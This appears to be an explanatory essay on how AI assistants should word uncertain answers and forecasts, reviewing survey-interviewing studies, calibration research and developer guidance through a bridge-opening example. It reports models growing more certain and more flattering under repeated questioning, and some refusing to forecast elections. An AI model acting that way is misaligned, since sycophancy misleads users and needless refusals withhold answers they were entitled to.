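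Schober and Conrad (1997) tested whether people who are asked the same question also understand it the same way. Professional interviewers phoned people in a laboratory and asked them questions from large American government surveys. Respondents answered from made-up documents such as receipts and floor plans, so the researchers knew the right answers. Half of the cases were easy because the documents fitted the question neatly, as when respondents had to decide whether an end table on a receipt counted as furniture. The other half were hard because the fit was less clear, as when the receipt was for a floor lamp, which the official definition of furniture excludes. Some interviewers followed the strict rule, while others could explain the official definitions in their own words whenever they thought it would help, even if the respondent hadn't asked.

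In *Conversational Interviewing and Data Quality*, Conrad and Schober compare strict interviews with flexible ones, which they call conversational. In easy cases, nearly every answer was right under both methods. In hard cases, 28% of answers were right in strict interviews and 87% in conversational ones. Conversational interviews took longer, with a median of 11.47 minutes compared with 3.41 for strict ones.

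*Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews* (Schober, Conrad and Fricker, 2004) added three intermediate interviewing methods. In one, interviewers could help only on request; in another, they had to read the definitions out word for word; and in the third, both restrictions applied. Accuracy in hard cases rose with interview length, by about 7 percentage points for each extra minute.

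Much of that time was wasted on easy questions, which needed no discussion. The interviewer and respondent used an average of 727 words on each one in the conversational interviews, compared with 158 in the strict ones. Help also had to address the respondent's problem. In 46 of the hard cases, interviewers gave an accurate but irrelevant part of the definition, and only 15 of those answers were right, hardly better than with no help.

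These hard cases were made up and might be rare in real life. So for *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, Conrad and Schober (2000) phoned 227 people at home and asked about their own housing and purchases. Everyone had a strict interview first. About a week later, 118 had another strict interview and 109 had a conversational one. Answers changed 11.0% of the time between two strict interviews and 21.8% when the second was conversational. For example, one woman said in her first interview that five people lived in her home. She mentioned that her sister was away at college, but the interviewer could only ask how many people she would say lived there. In the second interview, the interviewer explained that students living away don't count, and she changed her answer to four.

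In strict interviews, 57% of the purchases people listed fit the official definitions, compared with 95% in conversational interviews. The median conversational interview took 9 minutes, compared with 5 for the strict version. This increase was much smaller than in the laboratory, probably because hard cases were rarer.

In *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?*, West, Conrad and colleagues (2018) ran a national face-to-face survey and again got better answers from conversational interviews. There was an old worry that interviewers given this freedom would steer people's answers, but the study found that it did not substantially or frequently make answers depend more on who was asking. Conrad and Schober had warned against extending their results to opinions, but later research found that opinion questions benefited about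 as much as factual ones. However, questions about furniture and bedrooms are not forecasts, so the percentages don't apply to the bridge.

An assistant's position is closer to the respondent's than to the conversational interviewer's. It has to answer a question that somebody else wrote, whereas the interviewer in these experiments had the official definition and was helping somebody else to answer. Respondents rarely asked for help. In a sample of transcripts from the household survey, people in conversational interviews asked for clarification on 6 of 165 questions, although interviewers had told them to ask whenever they had the slightest doubt. Most of those who misunderstood "furniture" presumably felt no doubt. An assistant that asks only when it notices confusion would miss the same kind of misunderstanding.

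Unlike a survey agency, a user may have no definition to supply. Someone who asks whether the bridge will "open" by June may never have considered whether a ribbon-cutting on June 28 counts if the first cars cross on July 3. Explanations can also be a needless burden, even when they are free of error. In the same transcripts, 76% of the conversational interviewers' departures from the script did not change the answer. How much of that burden is worth imposing on a user depends on the stakes as well as the wording.

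Nearly all of the clarification in these experiments concerned what the words covered. Conrad and Schober also mention another kind of misunderstanding, which they did not test. A respondent who is asked "Last month how many meals did you buy in ..." may wonder whether to count the meals one by one, work from a usual weekly rate or give a general impression. The respondent knows what a restaurant meal is, but doesn't know how much work to put into the answer or how exact it should be. An interviewer could settle this by explaining what the survey's designers want. A user who asks about the bridge is in the designers' position, but may not have decided how much work or precision they want.

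## How language models hedge and what changes their hedging

If a model uses words like "probably" when it is unsure and not when it is sure, users can judge from the wording how far to trust an answer, even if they haven't decided how exact it needs to be. Researchers have mostly tested whether models do this with questions of fact, because they can mark those answers immediately, whereas they can't mark a prediction until the outcome is known.

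### Whether hedges track confidence

*Faithful calibration* is agreement between the confidence a model expresses and the confidence it has. It does not require the answer to be correct, so a model with high confidence in a wrong date is faithfully calibrated if it states the date without hedging.

An influential way to measure this comes from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*. It needs two numbers for each answer. *Decisiveness* is the probability that a reader would give the claim after seeing only the model's wording, so "She was born in 1981" comes out near 1 and "possibly in 1981" well below it. Yona and colleagues had a language model estimate this, and its estimates roughly matched how people read the same phrases. To estimate a model's confidence, they asked it the question 20 more times and counted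 the new answers that contradicted the first. If eight of the 20 did, its confidence was 0.6. The score for an answer that makes a single claim is

$$1 - |\text{decisiveness} - \text{confidence}|.$$

At a confidence of 0.6, a flat statement scores about 0.6, and a "probably" that readers take to mean 65% scores 0.95.

Yona and colleagues averaged these scores so that every level of confidence counted equally. Under that rule, a model that states everything flatly scores 0.5. The five models they tested, all from OpenAI and Google, scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with an ordinary prompt. The models didn't hedge at all, even on questions where their repeated answers disagreed.

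Adding an instruction to hedge when unsure raised the best score to 0.70, which Gemini Ultra reached on one of two sets of questions. A model that worded every answer to suggest a 50% chance would score higher, at 0.75. The hedges were only weakly related to the models' confidence. Instructing models to give a less specific answer when unsure of the details didn't help.

Those models are now several generations old, and the scores assume that "perhaps" expresses the same confidence in a model's answer as in a person's. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tests newer models without that assumption. If a model used "perhaps" in its own way but consistently, a user could still learn what it meant. Liu and Cohan tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they averaged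 the model's confidence over all the sentences that contained it, again estimating confidence from repeated answers.

Each hedge's average was fairly stable within one set of questions. On new questions of the same kind, it typically differed from the model's confidence in the sentence by 0.08 to 0.16. On a different set, the difference grew to between 0.12 and 0.29.

Different hedges also had similar averages, and moving a hedge to a new task changed its meaning about as much as swapping it for a different hedge. Liu and Cohan measured spread as the standard deviation divided by the mean. For GPT-5, the spread was 0.16 between different hedges on one set of questions and 0.18 for a single hedge across sets. The spread across sets was the larger of the two for 12 of the 13 models.

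The models seemed to rank their hedges in much the same order from task to task, but most of that agreement came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences. Larger models used their hedges more consistently but didn't distinguish between them any better. So a user can learn something from whether a model hedges, but not much from whether it says "perhaps" or "likely".

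This way of estimating confidence can overstate an assistant's confidence in a forecast. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 0.7 probability that a bridge will open by June. If researchers ask it 20 times whether the bridge will open by then, and it always gives the more likely answer, it will say "yes" 20 times and the method will put its confidence at 1. To test faithful calibration on forecasts, researchers would need to obtain the probability another way, such as by asking the assistant for it.

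### Turning a known probability into words

A model's hedges could fail to track its confidence because it has no clear estimate of that confidence, or because it is bad at putting an estimate into words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) looked at the second possibility by supplying the estimate. It gave nine models invented predictions about floods, cancer, gambling and other subjects, each with 100 numbers that represented a forecasting system's output. The models had to choose one of seven phrases from the IPCC's scale for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven phrases for how certain the prediction was. These two tasks correspond roughly to credence and support, respectively.

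The models usually picked the same phrase when they saw the same numbers again, but they didn't reliably use stronger phrases for higher numbers. A model would get this wrong if it called a 45% chance "likely" and a 55% chance "unlikely". "Miscalibrated" in the title refers to this kind of error, not to a mismatch between predictions and what later happened. The models did worse with certainty than with likelihood, and their choices also depended on the subject of the prediction.

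Cerda-Mardini and colleagues then gave the models the most likely value and a figure for how firm the prediction was, so they didn't have to work these out from the 100 numbers. The subject now mattered less, but the main problem remained, which suggests that much of the difficulty is in the wording itself. A model could also lose points just for using fewer than seven phrases. The nine models included GPT-5.4, but most were small.

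This is evidence about how models word forecasts, not how they make them. It is a reason to give the shop owner "about 70 percent" instead of "likely", since a model with the right number can still choose the wrong phrase for it.

### Wrong answers without a hedge

Ordinary users mostly see hedges they didn't ask for. *Wrong with Confidence* measured these unrequested hedges by giving five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version with a key detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The paper found that 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge.

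The 75.3% includes some answers with mild qualifications, because the researchers counted "I think" and "might" as hedges but put "likely" and "generally" in the same class as plain statements. Only 2.1% of wrong answers used words like "definitely". The prompt also asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging. The unhedged share ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super.

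The hedges appeared more often in wrong answers (24.7%) than in right ones (11.1%), and 64% of hedged answers were wrong. A reader who sees "I think" in one of these answers therefore has good reason to check it, but its absence is little reassurance, since 40% of the unhedged answers were also wrong.

The researchers summarised this with a measure called AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Pick one wrong answer and one right answer at random and see which has the more tentative wording. AUROC is the chance that it is the wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect signal scores 1 and a useless one scores 0.5. Going only by whether an answer has a hedge, the wrong answer alone has one in $0.247 \times 0.889$, or 22%, of pairs. The right answer alone has one in $0.111 \times 0.753$, or 8%. The remaining 70% are ties, so the result is

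$$0.22 + \frac{0.70}{2} = 0.57.$$

The researchers got a score of 0.56 when they also separated plain wording from "definitely". The score is so low mainly because most pairs are ties, in which neither answer has a hedge and the wording doesn't help.

The models did not clearly hedge their wrong answers more often when the key detail was removed, though they should have been more tentative. They hedged 27.3% of wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to complete ones, a difference small enough to be chance. On about a third of the incomplete questions, they asked what the user meant or declined to answer, a count that the researchers reached only after relabelling many replies. Otherwise they guessed, and 52.0% of the guesses were wrong, compared with 39.1% of answers to the complete questions. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions, or 5.7%, mentioned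 the missing detail or stated what the model had assumed.

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, found a similar habit in consumer chatbots' answers to 22 factual and civic questions. Some rules differ between the four nations of the United Kingdom, and several chatbots gave one nation's rules as if they applied everywhere. Someone in Scotland who got the English answer would have had no indication that Scotland's rules could be different.

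In both cases the models had to work out what a factual question was about, whereas in the bridge question only the register is unclear. A model could be better at resolving one kind of ambiguity than the other. But if models rarely mention that they have guessed which chief a user means, there is no particular reason to expect them to do so when they guess the register.

### Asking for a straight answer

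Models that hedge little by default may still hedge more or less on request. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), a first paper by a high-school student, tested this with 50 factual questions and 50 opinion questions, such as whether remote work is better than office work. Each question came in three versions, one that invited caveats, one with nothing added, and one that added, "I need a straight answer. No maybes, no qualifiers, just tell me." Three models answered each version once, giving 900 replies. GPT-4o-mini, one of the three models, scored each reply from 0 (no hedging) to 4 (dominated by doubt).

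| Version of the question | Opinion questions | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invites caveats | 2.38 | 0.81 |
| Bare question | 1.59 | 0.07 |
| Demands a straight answer | 0.43 | 0.00 |

The large fall from 2.38 to 0.43 on opinion questions separates two opposite requests, since inviting caveats is asking for hedging. Compared with the bare question, the invitation raised the score by 0.79 and the demand lowered it by 1.16. The demand also changed more than the tone, because "no qualifiers" tells the model what to leave out. The experiment therefore shows more clearly that models follow such instructions than that they react to a commanding manner.

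It also tested only small models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). It collected one reply per model and version, so we can't tell how much a second attempt would have differed. A person who rescored 100 replies gave the same score as GPT-4o-mini 67% of the time and was within a point 92% of the time. The gap between the versions is too large for these problems to explain, but the exact figures shouldn't be applied to other models.

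None of the questions was about the future, and the experiment didn't measure accuracy. Not measuring accuracy hardly matters for the factual questions, such as who wrote *Hamlet*, because there was little doubt to express, but it would matter a great deal for a forecast.

An explicit demand is also the easiest cue to notice. A model that stops hedging when a user says "no maybes" could still fail to infer what a user wants from a passing mention of a lease.

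### Removing the words without the doubt

If a user demands a straight answer about the bridge, an assistant can drop "I think" while remaining 70% confident, but the user is then less likely to learn how confident it is.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested how the first words of an AI system's reply affect whether people rely on it. They gave 25 people hard questions about capital cities, along with the opening of a reply, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's…", and asked them to either use the answer or look it up later. Participants used the answer only about 10% of the time when the opening expressed doubt, and nearly 90% of the time when it expressed certainty. The rate was also nearly 90% when the opening was plain, as in "The answer is…", so people evidently read the absence of a hedge as confidence.

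The damage can last. In a further experiment, new participants played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had decided well. For one group, the system expressed certainty about five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds and then worded its answers appropriately. This group made good decisions in 86% of the later rounds, compared with 98% for a group whose system had started out too hesitant. The questions were trivia and the participants were all in the United States, but the result suggests users forgive unnecessary hedging more easily than false certainty.

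"Probably yes" would still satisfy a user who only wants brevity. If the user will accept only a bare "yes", the assistant must either disobey or mislead them. One of the 900 replies partly did both. When asked for a straight answer on whether it is ethical to eat meat, Claude Haiku 4.5 said no, then added that leaving out the qualifiers had been "misleading".

A different failure occurs when the user's demand changes the assistant's credence. Suppose the assistant says "about 70 percent", the user replies "Come on, will it open or not?", and the assistant now says "about 90 percent". This is a kind of sycophancy, because the user has given no new evidence. Choosing words more carefully can't fix it, since "about 90 percent" may accurately report the assistant's new estimate. A bare "yes" when the estimate is still 70 percent misreports it, though the shop owner might sign the lease after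 either reply.

A researcher could separate the two failures by asking for a probability after each version of a question. If the probability stays at 0.7, only the form of the answer has changed. *Demands Are All You Need* scored only the wording, so it can't distinguish between them. When the model's answer on the ethics of eating meat changed from "it depends" to "no", the model may have revealed a leaning it already had or picked a side to satisfy the user.

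Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Too Much Into It?*, came closer to studying the effect of pressure. They gave eight models 604 stories about ambiguous social encounters and asked for possible explanations. They then asked three more times, the last time requesting a clearer answer, but added no new facts. The models' last replies expressed more certainty than their first.

A request for a clearer answer could make replies more certain by itself, so Fong and colleagues also made the same request with no earlier conversation. The replies were more certain when the repeated questions had come first, so the final request doesn't account for the whole rise. The researchers suggest that models may treat repeated questions as a sign of dissatisfaction and respond by sounding more decisive. The replies also became more favourable to the person asking, which fits that explanation but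 doesn't prove it.

These scores also describe only wording, so the models' underlying credences may not have changed. The stories had no correct explanation, and none required a forecast. Still, a user who asks about the bridge four times could easily get a firmer answer the fourth time for no good reason.

### Questions about the future

Some models have refused to forecast at all. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) used replies collected during the 2024 US presidential campaign, when researchers asked models to predict what percentages of voters would report a favourable or unfavourable opinion of a candidate in exit polls. For Kamala Harris, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 42% favourable and 51% unfavourable, and warned that these figures could change. The smaller Claude 3 Haiku often replied, "I will not speculate on or predict the results of hypothetical exit poll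 questions."

Yet Claude 3 Haiku did give usable percentages for Donald Trump. Pollsters had surveyed voters about both candidates all year, so a lack of evidence probably doesn't explain the difference. Parikh and colleagues suspect that companies had deliberately trained their models to avoid election predictions. Some refusals mentioned the risk of influencing voters, which fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it. The researchers also excluded GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro from the analysis for both candidates, without distinguishing models that refused from models whose replies were too disorganised to use.

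The answers some models gave lend some support to the caution of the others. All nine models that answered overestimated Harris's favourability compared with five real polls, and GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o put it above 80% when the polls showed opinion almost evenly split. A refusal would have been better for a user than those numbers, and the polls would have been better than either.

These are old models, and chatbots in 2026 have talked much more readily about who will win. In October, Wheeler told ten chatbots to read the polls and betting markets and then predict the US midterm elections, with one answer each and "no weaseling" (*I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, 2026). All ten predicted that the Democrats would win both the House and the Senate. Without the polls, six predicted that the Republicans would keep the Senate. The Democrats won both chambers, as the law firm WilmerHale reported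 in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026).

This was an informal test for a blog, but it illustrates how a demand for a best guess leaves out a chatbot's confidence. A chatbot that puts the Democrats' chances in the Senate at 55% and one that puts them at 95% will both answer "Democrats", so ten identical answers could come from ten chatbots that each only slightly favor them. The answers also weren't independent, because, as Wheeler points out, the chatbots had all read the same few websites. The change when Wheeler took the polls away is easier to defend than a change under pressure, since a forecaster with less evidence may reasonably reach a different conclusion.

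Chatbots can also answer by passing on someone else's forecast. *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) tested five chatbots, ten times each, with a user in Austin who wants to bet $100 on the Texas Senate race and asks for the odds and a place to bet. Of the 50 replies, 48 directed the user to a prediction market such as Kalshi or Polymarket. A market price is easy to defend because anyone can look it up, but it is the market's estimate, not the chatbot's. Because the user also asked for a place to bet, the experiment doesn't show how often chatbots would refer to a market if someone simply asked who would win. Fewer than half of the replies mentioned that Texas law prohibits betting on elections, which was arguably the caveat this user needed most.

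Fans and researchers tried out chatbots as forecasters before the football World Cup in June, and Spain, France and Argentina were the favourites, according to *AI取代章魚哥成世界盃預測利器 西班牙法國阿根廷最被看好* (Central News Agency, Taiwan, 2026). The report compares the craze to the one over Paul the Octopus, who "predicted" matches in 2010. Paul could only offer a best guess, but a chatbot can also say how likely its pick is. This matters in a tournament where even the favourite will probably lose.

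### Whether wording moves the forecast

The most direct evidence on how wording affects a model's probabilities comes from Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. They asked four models 100 yes-or-no questions about late 2024, after the models' training data ended, such as whether the company X would declare bankruptcy. A plain prompt asked only for a probability, and 37 others added something, such as advice to start from past frequencies or a warning about overconfidence.

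The average forecast varied little across the 38 prompts, from 42.7% to 47.9%. It was 45.3% with the plain prompt and 45.1% with a prompt that gave the model a high personal stake in the result. These two averages should be close if stakes don't affect credence, although individual forecasts may have moved in opposite directions and cancelled out.

Accuracy didn't change much either. In the main analysis, no prompt did significantly better than the plain one, and two did worse. One of these told the models to use Bayesian reasoning, which made their forecasts more decisive but less accurate. Their average distance from 50% rose from 13.4 points to 19.9.

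Longer instructions had larger effects. In a second experiment, which added two OpenAI reasoning models, the average forecast was 38.4% with a prompt about past frequencies and 50% with one that made the model work through a series of conditional odds. The questions were the same, so the two averages can't both match how often the events happened. Forecasts were significantly less accurate with the odds prompt than with the plain one. The prompts changed how the models reasoned without pushing for a particular answer, so the shift isn't sycophancy. But a model's forecast of 0.7 still depends partly on the method the user or developer suggested.

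Wording had its clearest effect on whether the models forecast at all. When a prompt told them not to give a forecast if they believed they couldn't, they gave none about 40% of the time, compared with less than 2% under the other prompts. The same models would therefore have given a number for most of the questions they skipped. Similarly, more survey respondents say they have no opinion when the interviewer offers that option. The forecasts the models did give were about as accurate as those under the plain prompt, so a user who writes "only answer if you can" may lose a forecast that was no worse than the rest.

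Every prompt in these experiments asked for a probability, so the models never had to infer what kind of answer the user wanted. Wheeler demanded a single pick and Parikh and colleagues demanded percentages, so the models in those studies didn't have to infer it either. None of the studies discussed here tests whether a model changes the form of its reply but keeps the same probability when a friend, a shop owner and a reporter ask the same forecasting question. The evidence that models adapt their hedging comes from factual and opinion questions, and the evidence that their probabilities are fairly steady comes from prompts that specify the kind of answer.

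### Possible causes in training

Companies usually train a chatbot in stages. They first train a *base model* to continue text, then train it on examples of good replies. In a further stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between pairs of replies, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If the people choosing dislike hedges, the chatbot will tend to hedge less.

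Zhou and colleagues found signs of this in models from 2023 and earlier. In the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families, base models used more expressions of doubt than of certainty, and models that had gone through the feedback stage did the reverse. A publicly available reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. These scores may not carry over to real replies, because the test replies were only openings, such as "I think it's", with no answer.

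The human choices behind that reward model show a much weaker preference. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the texts that people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% compared with 2.72%). People seem to have preferred plain statements to either. The comparison doesn't control for accuracy, so hedges may have been more common in rejected texts partly because writers and models hedge more when their answers are bad.

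*Demands Are All You Need* proposes nearly the opposite cause, that models learn to hedge on divisive questions because raters reward cautious, many-sided replies to them. Both accounts could be true if raters prefer plain answers about capital cities and balanced ones about the ethics of eating meat. That would fit the scores for the bare questions, which were 0.07 for facts and 1.59 for opinions. But the paper has no data on raters, and a model could also hedge more on opinion questions because they have no agreed answer.

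Another proposed cause is how developers test models. If a test gives points only for right answers, a model scores higher by guessing than by abstaining, just as bold respondents do on a political quiz. *Wrong with Confidence* cites this argument to explain why the models it studied so often guessed instead of asking what the user meant, but it didn't test the explanation. The argument is also weaker for hedges than for abstention, because "I think it's 1958" earns the same point as "1958", so the test neither rewards nor penalizes the hedge.

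The evidence on raters is the strongest of these, but it comes from models that companies have long since replaced. It helps explain the flat answers that Yona and colleagues found in 2024 better than it explains current models' answers. Developers can also adjust hedging deliberately, as OpenAI did in its March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant, so two models trained on similar human choices may still word the same doubt differently.

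## Choosing a reply when the request is unclear

An assistant that can't tell why someone is asking still has to reply, and some replies do much less damage than others when it has misjudged the person. For "Will the bridge open by June?" it could send any of these:

- A bare guess: "Yeah, I'd guess so."
- A sourced claim: "The bridge authority says it plans to open the bridge in June, after a final safety inspection."
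- A *layered answer*, which gives a guess, then a probability, then the grounds: "Probably. I'd put it at about 70 percent, because the authority plans a June opening and seven of ten similar bridges opened on time from this stage. One safety inspection remains."
- A *clarification request*, which asks what the user means or needs: "Is anything riding on it, or are you just curious?"

All four are compatible with a credence of 0.7. To compare them, suppose each one leaves the user worse off by an amount that depends on what the user wanted. The amounts below are invented.

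| Reply | User wants a best guess | User wants a considered forecast | User wants a defensible claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare guess | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Sourced claim | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Layered answer | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Clarification request | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A loss of 1 is roughly the annoyance of reading an unnecessary sentence. The loss of 20 is for a reporter who prints that the bridge will open and later has to publish a correction. The friend loses 4 from the sourced claim because they wanted an opinion and got something like an official statement. Everyone loses 2 from a clarification request because they have to read it, answer it and wait.

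Without any cue, the earlier example gave probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the three registers. The expected cost of the layered answer is then

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 3 = 0.9.$$

If the user adds "I'm putting this in a report", the probabilities become about 0.09, 0.45 and 0.45. The same sum for each reply gives:

| Reply | Expected cost with no cue | Expected cost after the report cue |
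|---|---|---|
| Bare guess | 2.6 | 10.0 |
| Sourced claim | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Layered answer | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Clarification request | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With no cue, the layered answer is clearly the best reply. Although 60% of users want a bare guess, it comes third because 2.0 of its 2.6 total comes from the one user in ten who would quote it. With these values, the bare guess can be the best reply only if fewer than about one user in 18 wants a defensible claim. That is probably true of some chats between friends, but an assistant that knows nothing about the user can't assume so.

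After the report cue, the sourced claim narrowly beats the layered answer. If its penalty for users who want a forecast were 2.5 instead of 2, the layered answer would win. A penalty of 2 does look low for a shop owner who needs odds and gets an announcement. So the example is much stronger evidence against the bare guess in a report than for choosing the sourced claim over the layered answer.

### When to ask

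If the assistant knew what the user wanted, it could always choose a reply with zero loss. Knowing would reduce the average loss by 0.9 when there is no cue, and by about 1.3 after the report cue. Asking for clarification is worthwhile only if the loss it imposes on the user is smaller than that reduction.

With a loss of 2, asking never beats the best answer in this table, whatever the assistant believes about the user. It ties only when the user is equally likely to want a best guess or a defensible claim and certainly doesn't want a forecast. The layered answer then has an expected loss of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2$, and the sourced claim has an expected loss of $0.5 \times 4 = 2$. Any chance that the user wants a forecast gives answering a lower expected loss than asking.

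Higher stakes could make asking the best choice. If every mistake were 2.3 times as bad and the penalty for asking stayed at 2, the layered answer would have an expected penalty of about 2.1 with no cue. After the report cue, mistakes would only have to be about 1.6 times as bad. A single very bad outcome could also be enough. If the penalty for giving a layered answer to the user who wants a defensible claim were more than 14 instead of 3, perhaps because the first sentence is going straight into a court filing, the assistant should ask even without a cue.

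Asking would also take less effort from users if they could tap a button marked "quick guess", "odds" or "something I can quote" instead of typing an explanation. If that lowered the penalty for asking to 0.5, asking would beat the layered answer in both columns.

However, the table assumes that the user's reply makes clear what they want. If one user in four replies "I just want to know if it'll open", the assistant learns almost nothing from those replies and still has to choose, so the expected loss from asking is about $2 + 0.25 \times 0.9$, or 2.2. Other users will give a clear answer that is wrong. A shop owner who hasn't worked out that the lease breaks even at 75% may say they want a quick guess. "What do you need it for?" is therefore a better question than "Would you like a guess or a forecast?", because the owner knows about the lease but may not know what a forecast would add.

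Survey interviewers who clarified their questions got better answers in hard cases but wasted a lot of time on easy ones. A chatbot trained on people's ratings may have the opposite problem and ask too rarely. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this happens because raters see only one reply at a time, so a clarification request looks unhelpful next to an answer. They instead simulate the user's next message and the assistant's next reply, and judge the request by the result. On ambiguous factual questions, models trained this way were better at finding the answer each user wanted. They could also learn to answer directly when there was no need to ask. The table should likewise judge a clarification request by what follows it, though these results aren't evidence about forecasts.

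The assistant can also answer and ask at once by adding an offer to the layered answer, such as "For a report, I can give you a sentence with a source." Suppose this lowers the loss for users who want a defensible claim from 3 to 1. With no cue, the offer reduces the average loss by $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$, so it is worth including if the loss from reading it is smaller than that. After the report cue, the reduction is about 0.9.

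Offers like this can become a nuisance if they end every reply. In March 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" such as "If you want…". The offer above is specific about what the user would get, but it would still be tiresome after every casual question about a bridge.

### What developers tell their models

The comparison above follows OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which tells the assistant to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking. Under the October 2025 version, the assistant should attempt the request and mention what further information would help, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the task is too unclear. Trivial clarifying questions may waste the user's time, so the assistant can state an assumption instead and let the user correct it.

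In OpenAI's worked examples, if a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should assume they mean Rochester, New York, and say so. If a user asks who is on "the roster of the giants", it should ask which team they mean or cover them all, unless it remembers that the user follows the San Francisco Giants. It should also ask for details before writing a Valentine's card to a user's husband, because a generic card would be nearly useless.

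The bridge question is more like the Rochester example. A reply written for the wrong register is still partly useful, and a layered answer covers several registers in a few lines. A reply that states an assumption can be just as short: "Assuming you're only curious, probably yes." The shop owner can correct the assumption, but only if they realise it affects the answer.

Under the 2025 text, an assistant should not ask for clarification when another program will read its output. An assistant filling in a spreadsheet column of opening dates should enter a date even if it doesn't know who will use the date. The developer is therefore responsible for providing a second column for the probability.

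The text's possible causes of uncertainty include predicting the future and ambiguity about what the user wants and how they might act on the answer. The bridge question involves both. OpenAI wants hedges to be tied to what the user will do, and to be more explicit when the assistant is less sure or an error would do more harm. By this standard, a light hedge is enough for the friend, but the shop owner needs a prominent one.

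One of OpenAI's examples resembles the choice between a sourced claim and an abstention. A user asks why one company wants to buy another, and neither company has given a reason. The approved reply describes what reports suggest, adds a possible reason and notes that neither company has confirmed anything. OpenAI rejects both a reply that states a reason as fact and one that calls the whole matter speculation. Although this example concerns motives rather than the future, "nobody knows when the bridge will open" has the same fault as calling the whole matter speculation.

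OpenAI has since revised the document three times. According to its release notes, the December 2025 version mainly added principles for users under 18. The August 2026 version clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, removed outdated guidance for models that don't reason before answering, and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The notes list no change to the advice on predictions or percentages.

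The October 2026 revision went further, basing the Model Spec on five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, summarises this value as understanding what people actually want instead of following their instructions word for word. A new subsection covers how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand the user, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The revision also removes most of the detailed style guidance, and the model should adapt its style to what people prefer.

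The revision gives more support to inferring whether a user wants a best guess or a defensible claim. Under the revision, users can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that they want one from what it thinks they'd like to hear. So it may infer that the shop owner wants a number, but not that the owner wants a high one.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions of the spec and found them similar in philosophy and practice. If a question is ambiguous, the model should cover all the possibilities where it can, as a layered answer does. It should also consider how users might respond to relevant information or to consequences they have overlooked, without treating its prediction of their decision as one they have already made. If a shop owner asks for a gut feeling and mentions a lease, the model would still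 give the gut feeling, but it could also point out that signing the lease may call for better odds than 70 percent. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases.

Instructions don't guarantee behaviour either. When OpenAI tested how well its models followed the *Model Spec*, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance. That score covers everything from handling dangerous requests to following the chain of command, so we can't tell from it how often the models hedge appropriately.

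Under Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, an assistant should express calibrated confidence and not be deliberately vague. Openly declining to answer doesn't count as vagueness, so the assistant can say "I don't have enough to go on" when that is true. "There are many factors to consider" is harder to defend when the assistant is 70% confident in an answer.

The constitution's honesty rules also apply only to sincere assertions, which are real claims that something is true. Persuasive writing at a user's request doesn't count, so Claude can write the shop owner a cheerful poster that says "The bridge opens in June!" without lying. But when the owner asks whether the bridge will open, the answer is a sincere assertion, however casual the question. A best guess must also be honest, and it is when the wording or the setting makes clear that it's a guess.

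### Words or a percentage

By default, the October 2025 *Model Spec* reserved percentages for people who explicitly request them, and nobody requested the one in the layered answer. But OpenAI classed this rule as a guideline, the lowest level of instruction in the document, which contextual cues can override without an explicit request. Mentioning a lease could therefore be enough to justify a percentage, which fits poorly with the rule's own wording. The October 2026 revision should make percentages easier to justify if the rule was a matter of style, since style now follows the user's preferences. It has less bearing on the rule if the concern was honesty.

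The rule also applied only to the assistant's confidence. For uncertain quantities, the same text recommended round numbers and, where appropriate, ranges. Its example is the number of large animal species that died out in the last ice age, for which "over 100" and "100-150" are acceptable but "127" is not. By analogy, an assistant could tell the shop owner that the bridge will probably open between mid-June and the end of September, but it couldn't volunteer how probable that was.

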